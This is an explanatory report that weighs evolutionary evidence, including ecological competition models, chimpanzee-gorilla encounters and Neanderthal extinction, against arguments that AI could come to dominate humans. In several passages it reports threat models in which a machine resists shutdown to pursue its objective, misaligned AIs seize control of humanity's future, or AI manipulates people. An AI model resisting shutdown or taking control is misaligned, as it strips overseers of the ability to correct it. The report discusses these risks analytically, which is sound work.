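# Do more intelligent species coexist with less intelligent ones? The evolutionary evidence and its use in arguments about AI risk

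## The two evolutionary arguments and what each one claims

People who argue about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) often appeal to evolution. Companies are building machines that match or exceed humans at a growing share of mental work, and no one alive has shared the planet with a more intelligent kind of being. The nearest thing to a precedent is the history of life, in which species of very unequal intelligence have coexisted for hundreds of millions of years.

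The two sides of the debate draw opposite lessons from that history. One side points to humans, who came to control the fate of gorillas, chimpanzees and most other large animals without being stronger or faster. Their argument, known as the second species argument, is that machines more intelligent than humans could likewise come to control humans. The other side points to the rest of nature, where more and less intelligent species coexist and a species can die out for reasons unrelated to intelligence. Its proponents did not name their argument, so this report calls it the coexistence argument.

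### The second species argument

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, named the argument in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), where he warned that humanity might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that performs well across about as wide a range of tasks as a person does.) The shortest step-by-step version is in AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk*, which Katja Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart compiled in 2024 for AI Impacts, a research project on the long-run effects of AI. Lightly reworded, it runs:

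1. Humans dominate other animal species mainly because humans think and coordinate better.
2. So if another "species" appears that does these things better than humans, it will come to dominate humans in the same way.
3. AI will in effect be such a species.
4. So AI will dominate humans.

Much depends on the word "dominate", which the list does not define. AI Impacts' longer companion page, *Second species argument for AI x-risk*, ties it to the observation that when humans and other animals want the same land, humans tend to get it. In this loose sense, one species dominates another if it can settle conflicts between them in its own favour. The page also draws the stronger conclusion that once a more capable "species" exists, people will no longer decide how things go, and most of the future's value will be lost. The loss of value follows from the loss of control only with a further premise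 about what the machines would do with that control.

Ngo argues that, unless people make a concerted effort to prevent it, there is a significant chance that four things will all happen: people will build AIs much more intelligent than humans, the AIs will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals, those goals will be misaligned, and the AIs will end up in control of humanity's future. Misaligned goals aim at outcomes people do not want, at the expense of what people do want. Ngo's claim does not cover a highly intelligent system that has no large-scale goals of its own, or one whose goals people share.

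Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, makes the comparison with gorillas. Some ten million years ago the ancestors of modern gorillas accidentally gave rise to the lineage that led to humans, and gorillas now have only as much future as humans permit. In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), which a Cato Institute review quotes on this point, Russell defines the gorilla problem as the question "whether humans can maintain their supremacy and autonomy" among machines of substantially greater intelligence. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, packs the reasoning into one sentence, which has three parts:

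1. Intelligence gives humans power over the world and over other species.
2. Humans will build systems with superhuman intelligence.
3. So humans face the problem of keeping power, permanently, over entities far more powerful than themselves.

Russell defines power as the ability to achieve one's objectives whatever others want or do. His version of the argument also does not assume that a machine wants to rule. People give a machine a fixed but imperfectly specified objective, and the machine pursues it anyway. Switching the machine off would defeat the objective, so a capable machine has reason to prevent this. This is a case of instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals have reason to seek the same means, such as survival and resources.

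Russell's argument poses a problem, and he leaves open that someone might solve it. Gardels's *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition* quotes a 2026 podcast interview in which Russell allowed that people might "coexist indefinitely and even flourish" with AI systems if designers build in safety from the beginning. He is not optimistic that they will. NDTV's *Can AI Destroy Humanity?* reports that in November 2026 he was still asking how anyone can keep power forever over more powerful entities, and that he said a positive answer seemed extraordinarily hard to find.

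Writers who find the comparison with other species useful still qualify it. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, calls it "suggestive, but far from airtight", pointing out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled their fate. AI Impacts lists a similar counterargument beside its own premises, that elephants have not obviously dominated beetles. It adds that human dominance may come less from the cognitive abilities of individuals than from culture, the knowledge that people store and pass on, and that large differences in power among human societies have not generally ended in extinction. Powerful countries arguably control weaker ones without wiping them out, and most colonies eventually gained independence.

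### The coexistence argument

In July 2023 the magazine *Noema* published a reply by four researchers who work on machine learning, neuroscience and mathematics. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, attack the belief that more intelligent species "naturally" drive less intelligent ones to extinction. Set out in steps, their reasoning is:

1. Superior intelligence is not what decides extinctions.
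2. Species form a web of mutual dependence with no top and no bottom, so extinction is not the outcome of a battle for dominance between two species.
3. When one species does eliminate another, it does so in one of three ways: by competing for resources, by hunting and over-consumption, or by changing the climate or the other species' surroundings until it can no longer live there.
4. None of these applies to AI as it stands.
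5. So AI acting on its own cannot cause human extinction in any of the ways in which extinctions have happened before.

To support the opening premise, Richards and colleagues cite the Late Devonian, more than 350 million years ago, when plants diversified rapidly and altered the atmosphere. This was probably one cause of a mass extinction that removed three-quarters of all species, many of them presumably more intelligent than plants. Richards and colleagues accept that a more intelligent species has sometimes eliminated a less intelligent one, but they know of no species other than humans that has done so.

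Richards and colleagues claim that biologists describe nature as a web. When biologists speak of dominance among animals, they usually mean a relation between individuals of the same species, such as two baboons in one troop. Ranking whole species, the paper argues, revives the old idea of a Great Chain of Being. It adds that natural selection is very likely to produce cooperation between species, including mutualism, in which both species gain in survival or reproduction.

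The argument then applies the three ways to AI in turn. AI does not compete with people for resources, because it depends on them for the energy, raw materials, chips and networks it needs to maintain itself. It also cannot physically hunt anyone. It could kill very large numbers of people with weapons of mass destruction, but only if governments first built such weapons and gave it autonomous control of them. As for the environment, AI's carbon emissions in 2023 were minuscule compared with those of construction and transport, and people decide how many data centres to build.

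The words "as it stands" limit the conclusion to an economy that still needs human labour. Richards and colleagues accept that if machines ran mining, shipping, power plants, chip factories and data-centre construction without people, a superintelligent AI might decide that humans were unnecessary and kill them. In 2023 they thought such an economy was unlikely for the foreseeable future, partly because robotics was advancing much more slowly than software. Until then, they argue, an intelligent machine would recognise that it depended on humans and try to preserve them, which makes mutualism much more likely than competition. They add that each major step towards full automation would be a "checkpoint" at which people could intervene. They also consider the objection that a machine might manipulate people into building the power plants or launching the weapons. They respond that it is better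 to work on the manipulation AI already makes possible, because predicting a superintelligence's tactics yields no concrete defence.

Philosophers who have examined the essay concentrate on its checkpoints. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) restate that part of the essay, along with remarks by other sceptics, as numbered premises. They list five checkpoints, from the decision whether to build a superintelligent AI at all to the ability to shut one down. They leave out the claims about plants, webs and extinction. Someone could accept what Richards and colleagues say about evolution but doubt that the checkpoints will give people time to intervene, or the reverse.

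Russell's chimpanzee analogy bears on the premise that there are only three ways. In a September 2026 interview, reported in NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, he said that chimpanzees cannot understand how humans could make them extinct, because they cannot begin to comprehend things like nuclear weapons. If people are to a superintelligence as chimpanzees are to people, a human list of possible dangers may have gaps that no human can see. Richards and colleagues draw their list from what biologists know about past extinctions.

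### Coexistence, dominance and deference

The two arguments do not quite contradict each other. AI Impacts concludes that AI will dominate humans, while Richards and colleagues conclude that current AI will not exterminate them. Someone who accepts both could expect humans to survive under AI's control.

Part of the confusion comes from three claims that people run together when they say that intelligent species live peacefully with others:

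- Intelligent species do not eliminate less intelligent ones. This is a claim about coexistence, in the ecologist's sense that two populations persist together over the long run. It implies nothing about how large either population is or how well its members live.
- Intelligent species do not dominate less intelligent ones. On this claim the more intelligent side lacks the ability to settle conflicts in its own favour, or has it no more often than the other side.
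- Intelligent species defer to less intelligent ones. Deference means that the more capable party lets the wishes or needs of the less capable one decide what it does.

Humans and chimpanzees show that one of these claims can hold while the others fail. The two species have coexisted for as long as there have been humans, so the claim about elimination holds for this pair, but the claim about dominance fails. The Conversation's *Your essential guide to the rise of the intelligent machines* contrasts several billion humans who have industry with a few hundred thousand chimpanzees who have simple wooden tools, and notes that the survival of many species now depends on human decisions about preservation. If a farmer and a troop of chimpanzees want the same patch of forest, people decide the outcome. The claim about deference also fails, at least as a general rule, because the animals' needs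 count only where some people have chosen to make them count. Reserves are a partial exception, since chimpanzees' needs do restrict what people may do inside them, but people set the boundaries and can change them. Russell's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019) describes the same situation, referring to species that "survive only because we deign to allow it".

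Deference and dominance can also go together. A parent can overrule a small child in nearly any dispute and still gets up at night when the child cries. Russell's own proposal for safe AI combines the two. He wants machines that are uncertain about what people prefer, and therefore defer to people and let themselves be switched off, however capable they become. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has a similar hope when he compares future AI to a mother and humanity to her baby. The AI researcher Yann LeCun denies that intelligence brings a wish to dominate, but this is a different point because it concerns the motive to dominate rather than the ability.

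Speakers in public debates mix these claims freely. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks their arguments into chains of steps. Among the pessimistic arguments, it finds 14 chains, from 12 speakers, that end with a misaligned superintelligence eliminating humanity. Another 6 chains, from 4 speakers, lead from a gap in intelligence to a loss of control, and then to manipulation, abuse and catastrophe. The coexistence argument addresses the elimination chains most directly. It is less relevant to fears of a slow loss of control, such as the process Russell described to NDTV in November 2026, in which people hand more and more of the running of their civilisation to machines and lose the skills to take it back.

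*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) uses evolutionary evidence to challenge the assumption that general intelligence is obviously valuable to the species that has it. The paper accepts that only an intelligent species could deliberately prevent a mass extinction. But it argues that no intelligent species has yet shown that it can prevent its own extinction, and that intelligence has added the dangers of nuclear war and engineered pandemics. This argument against building AGI does not depend on any claim about how one species treats another.

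### How biologists compare intelligence

Both arguments rank species by intelligence. Nobody disputes that an elephant is more intelligent than a beetle, but closer comparisons are harder, and biologists use several measures that do not always give the same ranking.

The oldest is relative brain size, brain size compared with what is expected for an animal's body size. Absolute size will not do, because large bodies come with large brains: an elephant's brain weighs more than three times as much as a human's. A common version for mammals, the encephalisation quotient (EQ), divides an animal's actual brain mass by the mass typical of a mammal of its weight:

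EQ = brain mass ÷ (0.12 × body mass<sup>2/3</sup>), with both masses in grams.

For a person of 65 kilograms, the formula predicts a brain of about 194 grams. An actual human brain weighs around 1,350 grams, which gives an EQ of about 7. Chimpanzees score between 2 and 3. EQ has known faults. Biologists disagree about the exponent, and changing it changes the ranking. An animal's score falls when it gains fat, even though it loses no ability. Capuchin monkeys, which are small, outscore gorillas, but *The Evolution of Intelligence* (2013) reviews behavioural research in which great apes consistently perform better than monkeys.

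Counting neurons avoids the correction for body size, but the comparison depends on which brain region is counted. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons. An African elephant's has roughly three times as many, but nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, a region best known for coordinating movement. Humans have about three times as many neurons as elephants in the cerebral cortex, which matters more for planning and reasoning. The choice of region is harder still for birds, which have no layered cortex like a mammal's. A raven's brain weighs only about 15 grams but holds around two billion neurons, because they are small and tightly packed.

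The remaining approach is to watch what animals can do. Dogs solve spatial puzzles and problems that require using a means to reach an end, and they follow human gestures and some human words. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025), which collects these findings, also reports that corvids, the family that includes crows and ravens, appear to solve problems about as well as chimpanzees. Great apes learn by imitation well enough to sustain simple cultures, sometimes cooperate to solve a problem, and can do simple arithmetic; some captive apes have learned basic sign language. Such tests measure behaviour directly but are hard to make fair. A task that requires hands suits an ape better than a dolphin. An animal that fails may lack the ability or may not care about the reward. Dogs have lived with people for many generations, which gives them an advantage over wolves in any test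 that relies on human gestures.

These difficulties arise because intelligence consists of many abilities. Russell notes that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, even for sequences of digits. Some critics conclude from such differences that "smarter than humans" has no meaning. Russell replies that better memory has done chimpanzees little good. Carlsmith uses "intelligence" for a loose cluster of abilities such as planning, learning and communicating. He compares it to the quality of houses, since one house can be better than another in many respects and a mansion can still be preferable to a shack.

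It is also unclear whether to measure the intelligence of individuals or of groups. Carlsmith observes that a single human without education or help would plausibly fare worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. Tests and brain measurements describe individuals, but the second species argument rests on human control over other species, which large groups achieved with inherited tools and knowledge.

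### How machines differ from species

The term "superintelligence" extends the comparison beyond any animal's intelligence. Swoboda and colleagues use the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of it as an intellect that greatly outperforms humans in virtually every domain of interest, including planning and persuasion. Richards and colleagues require slightly less, an AI that is generally better than humans at almost any cognitive task. Russell expects no single moment at which AI passes human intelligence, because machines gain different abilities at very different times; a chess program, for example, plans very well but remembers nothing.

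Calling such an AI system a "species" is a figure of speech, and one difference is its origin. People choose the data, training methods and uses of the systems they build, whereas chimpanzees did nothing to steer the evolution that led to humans. Carlsmith considers this a more important weakness in the analogy than the case of the mice, though he doubts that people's control will necessarily be adequate.

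Machines also reproduce differently from animals. An animal passes on half its genes and none of its memories, and its young take months or years to grow up. An engineer can copy a finished AI system, including everything it has learned, as fast as the hardware allows, and can edit the copy.

Computers also have advantages over brains in speed and size. Carlsmith, following Bostrom, notes that neurons fire at most some hundreds of times a second, while a modern processor runs at about two billion cycles a second, some ten million times faster. Nerve signals travel at some hundreds of metres a second, and light in an optical link travels about a million times faster. A brain has to fit inside a skull, whereas a supercomputer can fill a warehouse. These hardware advantages do not by themselves make a machine a better thinker, but they do mean that machines need not change at the pace of biological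 generations. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, builds on this point in TIME to argue that natural selection will act on AI systems and favour selfish ones.

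## Competition for the same resources

Richards and colleagues list competition first among the ways one species eliminates another. It can happen without the two species fighting or even meeting. If both live on the same limited food, whatever one eats is lost to the other, and the less efficient species can die out. Whether it does depends on how large the other's advantage is and how much their needs overlap. People arguing about AI usually discuss the advantage but not the overlap.

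### Gause's experiments

The Soviet biologist Georgy Gause described the classic demonstration in *The Struggle for Existence* (1934). He kept *Paramecium*, a genus of single-celled organisms that feed on bacteria, in glass tubes with a fixed ration of food. When *Paramecium aurelia* or *Paramecium caudatum* had a tube to itself, its numbers rose quickly, then more slowly, and levelled off at what the ration could support. When the two shared a tube, both populations grew at first, but *P. caudatum* then declined and disappeared within a few weeks.

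Gause also paired *P. caudatum* with a third species, *Paramecium bursaria*, and this time both survived. *P. caudatum* fed mainly on bacteria suspended in the liquid, while *P. bursaria* fed mainly on yeast that had settled at the bottom. *P. caudatum* could therefore coexist with another species as long as the two ate mainly different food.

Biologists call the general rule the competitive exclusion principle. *Neanderthal coexistence with Homo sapiens in Europe* gives the strict form, that complete competitors cannot coexist over the long term. Two species are complete competitors only if they need exactly the same things. Real species seldom do, so the useful question is how much their needs can overlap before they can no longer coexist.

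### The competition equations

Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra, working independently in the 1920s, supplied the mathematics that ecologists still use for this question. Wakano, Gilpin and colleagues (2018), in *Ecocultural range-expansion scenarios for the replacement or assimilation of Neanderthals*, build on these equations to study the meeting of two human species. In their basic form there is one equation for each species:

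dN<sub>1</sub>/dt = r<sub>1</sub>N<sub>1</sub> × (1 − (N<sub>1</sub> + b<sub>12</sub>N<sub>2</sub>) ÷ K<sub>1</sub>)

dN<sub>2</sub>/dt = r<sub>2</sub>N<sub>2</sub> × (1 − (N<sub>2</sub> + b<sub>21</sub>N<sub>1</sub>) ÷ K<sub>2</sub>)

The symbols have these meanings:

- N<sub>1</sub> and N<sub>2</sub> are the numbers of individuals in each species, t is time, and dN/dt is the rate at which a population grows or shrinks.
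- r<sub>1</sub> and r<sub>2</sub> are the intrinsic growth rates, the rates per individual at which each species multiplies when it has plenty of everything.
- K<sub>1</sub> and K<sub>2</sub> are the carrying capacities, the numbers of each species that the environment could support if the other were absent.
- b<sub>12</sub> and b<sub>21</sub> are the competition coefficients. b<sub>12</sub> is the burden that one individual of species 2 places on species 1, measured in individuals of species 1. If it is 0.5, two newcomers from species 2 use up as much of what species 1 needs as one extra member of species 1 would.

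A population stops changing when its bracket equals zero. Setting both brackets to zero and solving gives the numbers at which the two species can live together:

N<sub>1</sub> = (K<sub>1</sub> − b<sub>12</sub>K<sub>2</sub>) ÷ (1 − b<sub>12</sub>b<sub>21</sub>)

N<sub>2</sub> = (K<sub>2</sub> − b<sub>21</sub>K<sub>1</sub>) ÷ (1 − b<sub>12</sub>b<sub>21</sub>)

This balance is stable if both numbers are positive and b<sub>12</sub>b<sub>21</sub> is less than 1. If K<sub>1</sub> rises above K<sub>2</sub> ÷ b<sub>21</sub>, the formula gives a negative number for species 2. A full population of species 1 then leaves species 2 no room to grow, and species 2 shrinks to zero however many individuals it starts with. The growth rates do not appear in the solution, so in this model faster breeding changes how long the competition takes but not which species survives.

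If two species each have a carrying capacity of 1,000 and both competition coefficients are 0.5, each population settles at (1,000 − 500) ÷ 0.75, or about 667. Suppose species 1 then finds a better way to use the environment, which raises its own carrying capacity and changes nothing else. The table shows the results, first for coefficients of 0.5 and then for coefficients of 0.1.

| Competition coefficients | Capacity of species 1 | Capacity of species 2 | Species 1 settles at | Species 2 settles at |
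|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 667 | 667 |
| 0.5 | 1,900 | 1,000 | 1,867 | 67 |
| 0.5 | above 2,000 | 1,000 | its full capacity | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 909 | 909 |
| 0.1 | 1,900 | 1,000 | 1,818 | 818 |
| 0.1 | above 10,000 | 1,000 | its full capacity | 0 |

Species 2's survival depends as much on how far the two species' resource use overlaps as on species 1's superiority. If the environment can support 1,900 individuals of species 1, species 2 keeps 818 individuals when the overlap is small (competition coefficients of 0.1) but only 67 when it is large (coefficients of 0.5). To eliminate species 2, species 1 would need a carrying capacity more than ten times that of species 2 in the first case, but only a little more than twice in the second.

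Two species can coexist in the ecologist's sense even when one has lost most of its population. In the row with 67 survivors, species 2 persists indefinitely in the equations, but with less than a tenth of the population it would have alone. One epidemic or bad winter could wipe out a real population of that size.

### Chesson's condition

The ecologist Peter Chesson put the trade-off between overlap and advantage into a single condition. Two competitors can coexist if

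ρ < κ<sub>1</sub>/κ<sub>2</sub> < 1/ρ

where ρ (rho) is niche overlap, on a scale from 0 for no shared needs to 1 for identical needs, and κ<sub>1</sub>/κ<sub>2</sub> (kappa) is the ratio of the two species' competitive abilities. In the Lotka–Volterra equations, ρ is the square root of b<sub>12</sub>b<sub>21</sub>, and the ratio of abilities is K<sub>1</sub>/K<sub>2</sub> multiplied by the square root of b<sub>21</sub>/b<sub>12</sub>. When the coefficients are equal, the ratio of abilities is simply the ratio of carrying capacities. An overlap of 0.5 then allows any ratio between one half and 2, which is where the threshold of 2,000 in the table comes from. An overlap of 0.9 allows only ratios between 0.9 and about 1.11, so an advantage of 12 per cent is enough to eliminate the weaker side.

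The condition explains why both sides of the AI debate can find supporting examples. A species with an enormous advantage can live indefinitely beside one whose needs barely overlap with its own, as people do beside beetles, while a species with a tiny advantage can eliminate one nearly identical to itself. The claims that more intelligent species eliminate less intelligent ones and that they coexist with them are both incomplete without specifying how much the species overlap. Intelligence affects the outcome only if it makes a species better at getting or using what both need, or changes what it needs.

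Overlap is hard to measure in the wild, but geneticists have estimated it for one prehistoric encounter. When farmers spread across Europe, they met hunter-gatherers, and in central Europe the two groups lived side by side for a long time. *Local increases in admixture with hunter-gatherers followed the initial expansion* fits a Lotka–Volterra model to genetic data and finds that such a long cohabitation requires a competition coefficient of only about 0.2, as if the groups had competed for about a fifth of their resources. The farmers' effective population, a genetic measure related to the number of people who breed, was three to seven times larger than the hunter-gatherers'. Competition may have been low because early farmers settled where hunter-gatherers did not live. Both groups were modern humans, so the case is not evidence about unequal intelligence, but it does show a much larger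 population failing to displace a smaller one quickly because the two lived differently.

### Chimpanzees and gorillas

Among large-brained animals, chimpanzees and gorillas are a natural test case, because they share forests over most of the gorillas' range and eat many of the same foods. *Lethal coalitionary attacks of chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes troglodytes) on gorillas* (Southern, Deschner and Pika, 2021) gives the overlap in diet as 50 per cent in Kahuzi-Biega, in the Democratic Republic of Congo, and 60 to 80 per cent in Loango, Lopé and Ndoki, further west. These percentages are not competition coefficients, because two species can eat the same fruit without harming each other if there is more than both can finish. The strength of competition depends on how they manage when fruit runs short.

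When fruit is scarce, gorillas rely more on leaves, stems and other fibrous plants and stay where these are abundant, while chimpanzees range widely in search of fruit and use tools to reach other food. *A new southern limit for the distribution of African great apes*, a survey of the Mayombe forest in Angola, found both species at some of the same sites but never at the same time, a pattern that researchers have also reported from Loango. Using sites at different times reduces direct contact, much as feeding at different depths separated Gause's *Paramecium*. Surviving pairs of species are a biased sample, though, because any pair of ape species that failed to divide its food is no longer there to study.

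The longest record of encounters between chimpanzees and gorillas comes from the Goualougo Triangle, a forest in the Republic of Congo where observers follow groups of both species every day. In *Interspecific interactions between sympatric apes* (2022), Crickette Sanz, an anthropologist at Washington University in St. Louis, and colleagues combined about twenty years of these observations with every published report they could find. ("Sympatric" species live in the same area.) They counted 206 interactions at Goualougo between 1999 and 2020 and another 33 in reports from eight sites, according to ScienceAlert. The encounters ranged from play to lethal aggression. WashU's *Study reports first evidence of social relationships between chimpanzees, gorillas* describes young apes at feeding sites seeking out particular partners of the other species to play with, and relationships that lasted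 for years.

At Loango the relationship looked equally peaceful until 2019. Between 2014 and 2018, Southern and colleagues saw one chimpanzee community meet gorillas nine times without violence, and twice the apes fed together in a fruiting tree. On 6 February 2019, 27 chimpanzees came upon five gorillas at the edge of the chimpanzees' territory. The silverback, the group's adult male, knocked an adolescent chimpanzee into the air. About nine male chimpanzees surrounded the silverback and repeatedly jumped on him and hit him until he retreated, and the chimpanzees took and killed an infant gorilla. The encounter lasted 52 minutes. On 11 December, 27 chimpanzees met seven gorillas, again near the boundary, and killed another infant during a 79-minute encounter.

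Southern and colleagues consider hunting, competition and territorial behaviour as explanations. The chimpanzees did not behave as they do when hunting. They screamed and displayed long before the killings, lost their excitement once the infants were dead, and left the first body uneaten, although one adult female ate most of the second. Competition fits the timing better, because both attacks fell in months when food was scarce and the species' diets overlapped heavily, while the species fed together in April, when overlap was relatively low. The attacks also resembled chimpanzee attacks on neighbouring chimpanzee communities. Two events are too few to decide between these explanations, and the human observers may have influenced the second attack by frightening the silverback away.

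Despite these killings, no one has shown that chimpanzees threaten gorillas as a species. Southern and colleagues attribute the decline of both apes mainly to people. The two apes therefore support the view that intelligent animals with similar diets can coexist for a very long time, even if individuals are occasionally killed. But they are close in ability, so they are a weak test of what happens when intelligence differs greatly. The chimpanzees' advantage over a much larger animal came from numbers and cooperation, and AI Impacts describes a similar advantage when it says that humans coordinate better than other species.

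### Neanderthals and modern humans

Neanderthals are the closest known relatives of modern humans to have met them and disappeared. They had been the only human species in Europe for about 350,000 years when modern humans spread across the continent. Estimates of how long the two overlapped vary with the region and the dating. Wakano and colleagues estimate about 5,000 years in Europe, from about 45,000 to 40,000 years ago. *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration* (Kolodny and Feldman, 2017) gives an overlap of 10,000 to 15,000 years for Europe and the Levant (the lands at the eastern end of the Mediterranean) together, including a few thousand in western Europe.

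Modern humans replaced Neanderthals unevenly. UNIAN's *Neanderthals Did Not Go Extinct Because of the Climate* describes a cave in the Rhône Valley in France where archaeologists found a modern human child's tooth from about 54,000 years ago in layers that alternate with Neanderthal ones. The article also reports that geneticists at Princeton University have identified at least three waves of interbreeding, about 200,000–250,000, 100,000–120,000 and 50,000–60,000 years ago. A few per cent of the DNA of people whose ancestry lies outside Africa comes from Neanderthals, so some researchers speak of assimilation rather than extinction, though no separate Neanderthal population survived.

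Competition is an obvious possible explanation for the Neanderthals' extinction because they and modern humans lived in much the same way. In *Neanderthal Extinction by Competitive Exclusion*, Banks, d'Errico and colleagues (2008) combined dated archaeological sites with simulations of the period's climate to reconstruct where each population could live, and concluded that the two exploited similar niches. In Chesson's terms, niche overlap was high, so even a modest advantage could have been decisive. Researchers disagree about whether modern humans had an advantage and, if so, what it was.

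#### An advantage in culture

*An ecocultural model predicts Neanderthal extinction through competition with modern humans* (Gilpin, Feldman and Aoki, 2016) uses the Lotka–Volterra equations but lets carrying capacity depend on culture. A larger population produces more innovations, which raise its level of culture, and a higher level lets the same land support more people. Because of this feedback, a population on its own can settle into one of two states, either large with an advanced culture or small with a simple one. Two populations with identical brains could end up in different states through historical accident.

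When two populations compete for the same resources, a small one with a higher level of culture can displace a larger one with a lower level. Gilpin and colleagues find this more likely when populations grow faster than culture changes, because the losing side has no time to catch up. It is also more likely when the cultural difference makes competition harsher.

Wakano and colleagues later added geography and examined the case in which Neanderthals and modern humans are equal in every respect, including learning ability. As in the worked example, if an advanced culture triples the number of people the land supports, a population with the simpler culture cannot persist beside it once the competition coefficient exceeds one third. In simulations, modern humans can spread in two waves, first a sparse one with few skilled people, then a denser one set off by cultural differences. The two species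 coexist over large areas for a long time before any replacement, unless the overlap in their resource use is extremely high. The model leaves out interbreeding and assumes uniform terrain.

#### Migration and chance

Kolodny and Feldman ask whether modern humans needed any advantage to replace Neanderthals. In their model, no band is better than any other. The model divides the world into Africa, full of modern human bands, and Europe with the Levant, full of Neanderthal bands. At each step, a randomly chosen band dies out, and a copy of another randomly chosen band from the same region takes its territory. Occasionally, a band from Africa migrates north and may take the empty territory instead.

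If migration runs only northwards, Neanderthals always disappear eventually. Their share of the bands changes at random, and new migrants can replace modern humans who die out in Europe, but no one can replace the Neanderthals once they reach zero. If bands migrate in both directions, either species can replace the other, and the one with the larger home population is more likely to do so than its share of the total would suggest.

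One-way migration guarantees the outcome, so the useful test is whether chance could have produced it fast enough. Kolodny and Feldman ran 500 simulations for each population size and compared the time replacement took with an overlap of 12,000 years. For a European population of 5,000 people in bands of 50, they could reject chance alone only if a territory changed hands less than about once in 500 years. Small groups of hunter-gatherers plausibly died out or moved more often than that.

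A reply, *Comparing fitness and drift explanations of Neanderthal replacement* (2018), points out that such models need particular starting conditions, such as a larger modern population or a higher rate of migration out of Africa. These conditions may themselves reflect an advantage. If modern humans were more numerous because they got more food from the same land, a model that takes their numbers as given already assumes they were superior. Kolodny and Feldman show that a contest between equals could have ended the same way, but they cannot show that the two species were equals.

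Other models leave out competition. Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues (2019), in *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity might be sufficient*, argue that Neanderthals were already so few that inbreeding, difficulty in finding mates and bad luck could have driven them extinct even if they had matched modern humans in every ability. *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe* (2026) weakens the inbreeding part of this explanation. It compares early Neanderthals with some of the last ones and finds no significant increase in harmful mutations. Geneticists have seen such an increase in other species on the way to extinction.

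In *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution*, Amadei, Lin and Fattorini (2025) propose that modern humans absorbed Neanderthals instead of outcompeting them. In their model, small groups of modern humans repeatedly join Neanderthal communities and have children with them, and after 10,000 to 30,000 years almost no Neanderthal genes remain. Neither species has an advantage, but the model assumes a practically unlimited supply of modern humans.

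#### Climate against competition

Europe's climate was changing abruptly during these millennia, which could also explain the Neanderthals' extinction. Axel Timmermann tested this explanation against competition in *Quantifying the potential causes of Neanderthal extinction* (2020), using a computer model in which Neanderthals and modern humans move across a map as temperature and vegetation change. In the model, the rapid climate swings of the last ice age mattered in some regions, especially northern Europe, but did not drive the extinction as a whole. The model produced a realistic extinction only when modern humans were considerably better than Neanderthals at exploiting scarce food.

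The newest simulations also suggest that climate alone did not wipe out the Neanderthals, but that modern humans need not have had superior ability to displace them. A team led by Marco Vidal-Cordasco at the University of Cantabria published the simulations in *Science Advances* on 20 November 2026, and Infobae's *Cómo el Homo sapiens habría sellado el destino de los neandertales* (2026) describes the work. The team used past climate and animal populations to estimate how many people each part of Europe could feed between 55,000 and 27,000 years ago, then ran thousands of simulations with and without modern humans. Neanderthals survived in 98 per cent of the runs in which modern human numbers stayed low, even when the environment deteriorated severely. Their risk of extinction rose sharply as modern humans multiplied and spread.

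Contact between groups was critical to survival, and isolated bands disappeared first. In bad periods Neanderthals abandoned territory, as they must have done many times before, but modern humans now blocked their return. According to Infobae, modern humans did not need better technology or fighting to do this.

DNA evidence roughly fits the timing. *Archaeogenetic insights into the demographic history of Late Neanderthals* (Fotiadou, Pedersen and colleagues, 2026) finds that the Neanderthals' effective population fell sharply from about 45,000 years ago to a low about 42,000 years ago. Events may have differed between regions. *Pathways at the Iberian crossroads* (Shao, Klein and colleagues, 2025) uses a model of present-day Spain and Portugal and finds that Neanderthals there lived mainly in coastal refuges and were already declining when modern humans arrived, and that a severe cold period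 probably hastened their disappearance.

Many models with incompatible assumptions can reproduce the disappearance, so reproducing it is weak evidence for any one of them. The comparisons with and without modern humans are more informative, and they suggest that modern humans were the main cause across the continent. It remains unclear whether modern humans were more intelligent. Only Timmermann's model requires them to be more effective at getting food, and better tools or habits could explain that as well as greater intelligence could.

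This supports Richards and colleagues' premise that superior intelligence does not decide extinctions. But it also removes any reassurance that premise might offer about AI, because Neanderthals may have lost their continent to a species that was no cleverer than they were, only more numerous, better connected or equipped with a more productive culture. Machines that engineers can copy at will could have all of these advantages without being superintelligent.

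### How far AI and humans need the same things

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, compares advanced AI to an invasive species, which is brought to a new place deliberately or by accident and may spread there at the expense of native species. The paper first considers predators and prey, which can persist together partly because the predator needs its prey. It calls this a poor comparison because predator and prey occupy different niches, whereas Bengio and his colleagues expect AI and humans to overlap heavily, since companies design AI systems to do what people have traditionally done. A native species that faces a newcomer with large structural advantages tends to end up in a diminished role, if it survives. Bengio and his colleagues consider the same outcome a real possibility for humans if companies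 build superintelligent agents.

Richards and colleagues, by contrast, see no competition for resources, since people supply AI with everything it runs on. The two positions concern different parts of a niche, so they conflict less directly than they seem to. Bengio and colleagues are writing about what AI does, and Richards and colleagues about what it needs and where it gets it. Only needs enter into the Lotka–Volterra equations. Two insect species that pollinate the same flowers do the same job, but they compete only if something they both need, such as nectar or nesting sites, runs short.

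A machine can harm animals or people without competing for their food if it takes over the work that earns them a living. Tractors do not eat hay, yet the number of horses and mules on American farms fell from about 26 million around 1918 to about 3 million in 1960. Farmers had fed the animals in return for work, and stopped breeding them once tractors did the work more cheaply. Most people buy their food with wages, so a machine that replaces their labour could likewise reduce what they can buy without consuming any of it.

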